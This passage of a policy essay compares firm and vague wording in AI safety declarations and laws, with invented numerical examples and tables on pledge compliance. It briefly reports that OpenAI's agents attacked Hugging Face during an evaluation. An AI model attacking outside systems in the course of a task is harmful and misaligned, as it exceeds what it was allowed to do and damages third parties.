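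In an article for the political science site Good Authority, Linos and Pegram saw a similar risk in the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Its terms on cutting emissions are firm, but it requires countries to plan for the effects of a warmer climate only "as appropriate". The frontier developers who signed the Paris Declaration on AI used the same phrase about outside evaluation.

### How far this carries over to AI companies

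Frontier developers resemble those authoritarian governments only in that they find outside oversight burdensome but want credit for accepting it. If the same logic holds, they will keep the firm promises and do less on the flexible ones. METR's list of published frameworks and the Future of Life Institute's scorecard could serve the same purpose as the "A" grades.

However, anyone can read a law and see whether a human rights body may hear complaints. A developer tests its models on its own premises, so even a firm promise of two weeks' testing is hard to check unless it comes with a report or an outside witness. A country also designs its institution once, while a developer decides how to test each new model and can rewrite its framework between models. A developer that tests for an extra month may also lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a country doesn't lose business to its neighbours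 by letting a human rights body hear complaints.

The companies also helped write many of their own pledges. Linos and Pegram expect their finding on firm terms to apply well to texts that the parties negotiated properly. They are less sure about flexible terms, because a party that bargained over a clause may feel more bound by it.

Wang and colleagues' scores are a reason not to put too much weight on wording. Companies that had signed the same White House commitments got very different scores, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. The wording was nearly identical for all the companies, so it can't explain those gaps. Wang and colleagues still recommend that future pledges specify the goal and what evidence would show it had been met, which would at least make a broken promise easier to recognise.

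### How likely must a vague text be to succeed?

Suppose Norvia hosts a summit and has to choose between two drafts. All the numbers here are invented. The precise draft specifies the tests, the testers and the dates, and would cover 20% of frontier developers. It has a 60% chance of becoming law, so its expected coverage is 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% of frontier developers.

The vague draft would cover 90% of developers. If its chance of becoming law is *p*, it does better when *p* is above 13.3% (0.90 × *p* > 0.12). This low threshold helps explain why hosts find long lists of signatories attractive.

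But the calculation assumes that both laws would be equally good. If the law that came from the vague draft required only half as much testing, *p* would have to be above 26.7%. The same would be true if the precise draft later doubled its membership, as Abbott and Snidal's small groups sometimes do.

Delay also changes the result. Suppose the precise draft would become law after two years and the vague one after five, and Norvia cares about average coverage over ten years. The precise draft would be in force for eight of those years, so its expected average is 12% × 0.8 = 9.6%. The vague draft would be in force for five, so its expected average is 90% × 0.5 × *p*, or 45% × *p*. The vague draft now gives higher expected coverage only if *p* is above 21.3%.

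That figure assumes that the governments never return to the precise draft. If the vague one fails, they might adopt the precise one in year five instead:

| What happens to the precise draft if the vague one fails | Chance the vague draft needs |
|---|---|
| Governments drop it for good | 21.3% |
| They return to it in year five, and it has a 20% chance | 17.7% |
| They return to it in year five, and it still has a 60% chance | 9.2% |

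For the last row, the fallback is worth 12% × 0.5 = 6%, so the vague draft is better if 45*p* + 6(1 − *p*) is greater than 9.6. This comparison slightly favors the vague draft, since governments that failed with the precise one could also try the vague one later. Still, judging by the table, the delay seems to matter less than whether support for a precise rule survives it.

Norvia might not have to choose. The EU signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and its lawmakers reached a political agreement on the AI Act the next month. A vague declaration may carry very little risk for a government that already has a bill in progress, but it is riskier for a government that would otherwise have started writing one.

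### Goal, method, responsible actor and deadline

A text on testing can be ambiguous about how safe a model must be, how to test it, who must act, or by when. These have had different histories in AI:

| What the text leaves open | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: how much risk is too much | "Unreasonable" risk in the OECD and G7 texts | Binding laws came, but companies still mostly set their own limits |
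| Method: which tests to run | "Safety testing" in the Bletchley Declaration | Institutes developed joint tests, and the EU required state-of-the-art ones |
| Responsible actor: who tests or checks | The Seoul pledge to explain outsiders' role, "if at all" | Uneven practice; only the EU's Code makes outside evaluation the default |
| Deadline: when to act | The Seoul pledge to report publicly, with no date | Google published its documentation weeks after its model |

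Binding duties to test have coexisted with ambiguity about the method, which is reasonable because the best tests keep changing. Laws have also passed with the goal left ambiguous. In California, for example, developers still choose their own thresholds.

Lapses are more common where a text leaves the actor or the deadline open. More countries back UNESCO's recommendation than any of the other texts, but Golpayegani and colleagues note that it is addressed to governments and offers companies only "ethical guidance", so it places no duty on model developers. By contrast, the Seoul companies' promise to publish frameworks named both an actor and a date, and several companies published theirs in the last days before the deadline.

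A date isn't enough by itself. The ministers in Seoul had one for their "ambition" to propose risk thresholds, and they didn't fulfill it. A firm date can also be too narrow. A duty to test before public release would not have required any tests before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an evaluation. Drafters could apply Canfil's distinction by setting a firm deadline for each stage of a model's life and defining the stages broadly.

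Still, the pattern may have more to do with cost than with wording. The leading companies already had safety frameworks before Seoul. They could easily accept firm wording about something they were already doing, which is precisely the problem that Linos and Pegram's accidental text avoids. Sorting four of the Seoul promises by both wording and cost gives this:

| | Fairly cheap for those who had to act | Costly |
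|---|---|---|
| Firm wording | Publish a safety framework: 12 of 20 companies did | Don't develop or deploy above the threshold: six companies adopted the whole promise, and leading ones later weakened their pause pledges |
| Flexible wording | Build a network of institutes: governments launched it within six months | Propose shared risk thresholds: governments agreed on none |

In all four cells, the burden a promise places on companies predicts the result at least as well as its wording does. Promises that burdened companies less did better, even when they were loosely worded. Four promises are far too few to settle the matter, and the promise not to deploy is less firm than it looks, since each company sets its own threshold. Firm wording did have one clear benefit, because it let METR name the eight companies that had not published a framework.

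Incidents are a poor explanation for the testing laws, because the EU, California, New York and South Korea had all passed theirs before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack does help explain later events, including the Call for Control and the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It may also have made leaders more willing to write "mandatory". If so, the firm wording was a result of the alarm and would have contributed little to any law that followed.

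Domestic politics explains more than ambiguity does about which governments adopt binding duties. Japan and South Korea accepted the same ambiguous wording when they joined the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, but only South Korea then made risk assessment a legal duty. California signed neither declaration and regulated frontier developers anyway. Its legislators left the choice of testers to the companies, much as the Seoul text had, but they did so after removing an audit requirement to satisfy the bill's opponents. Those opponents would probably have fought the audits just as hard if the Seoul text had been firm.
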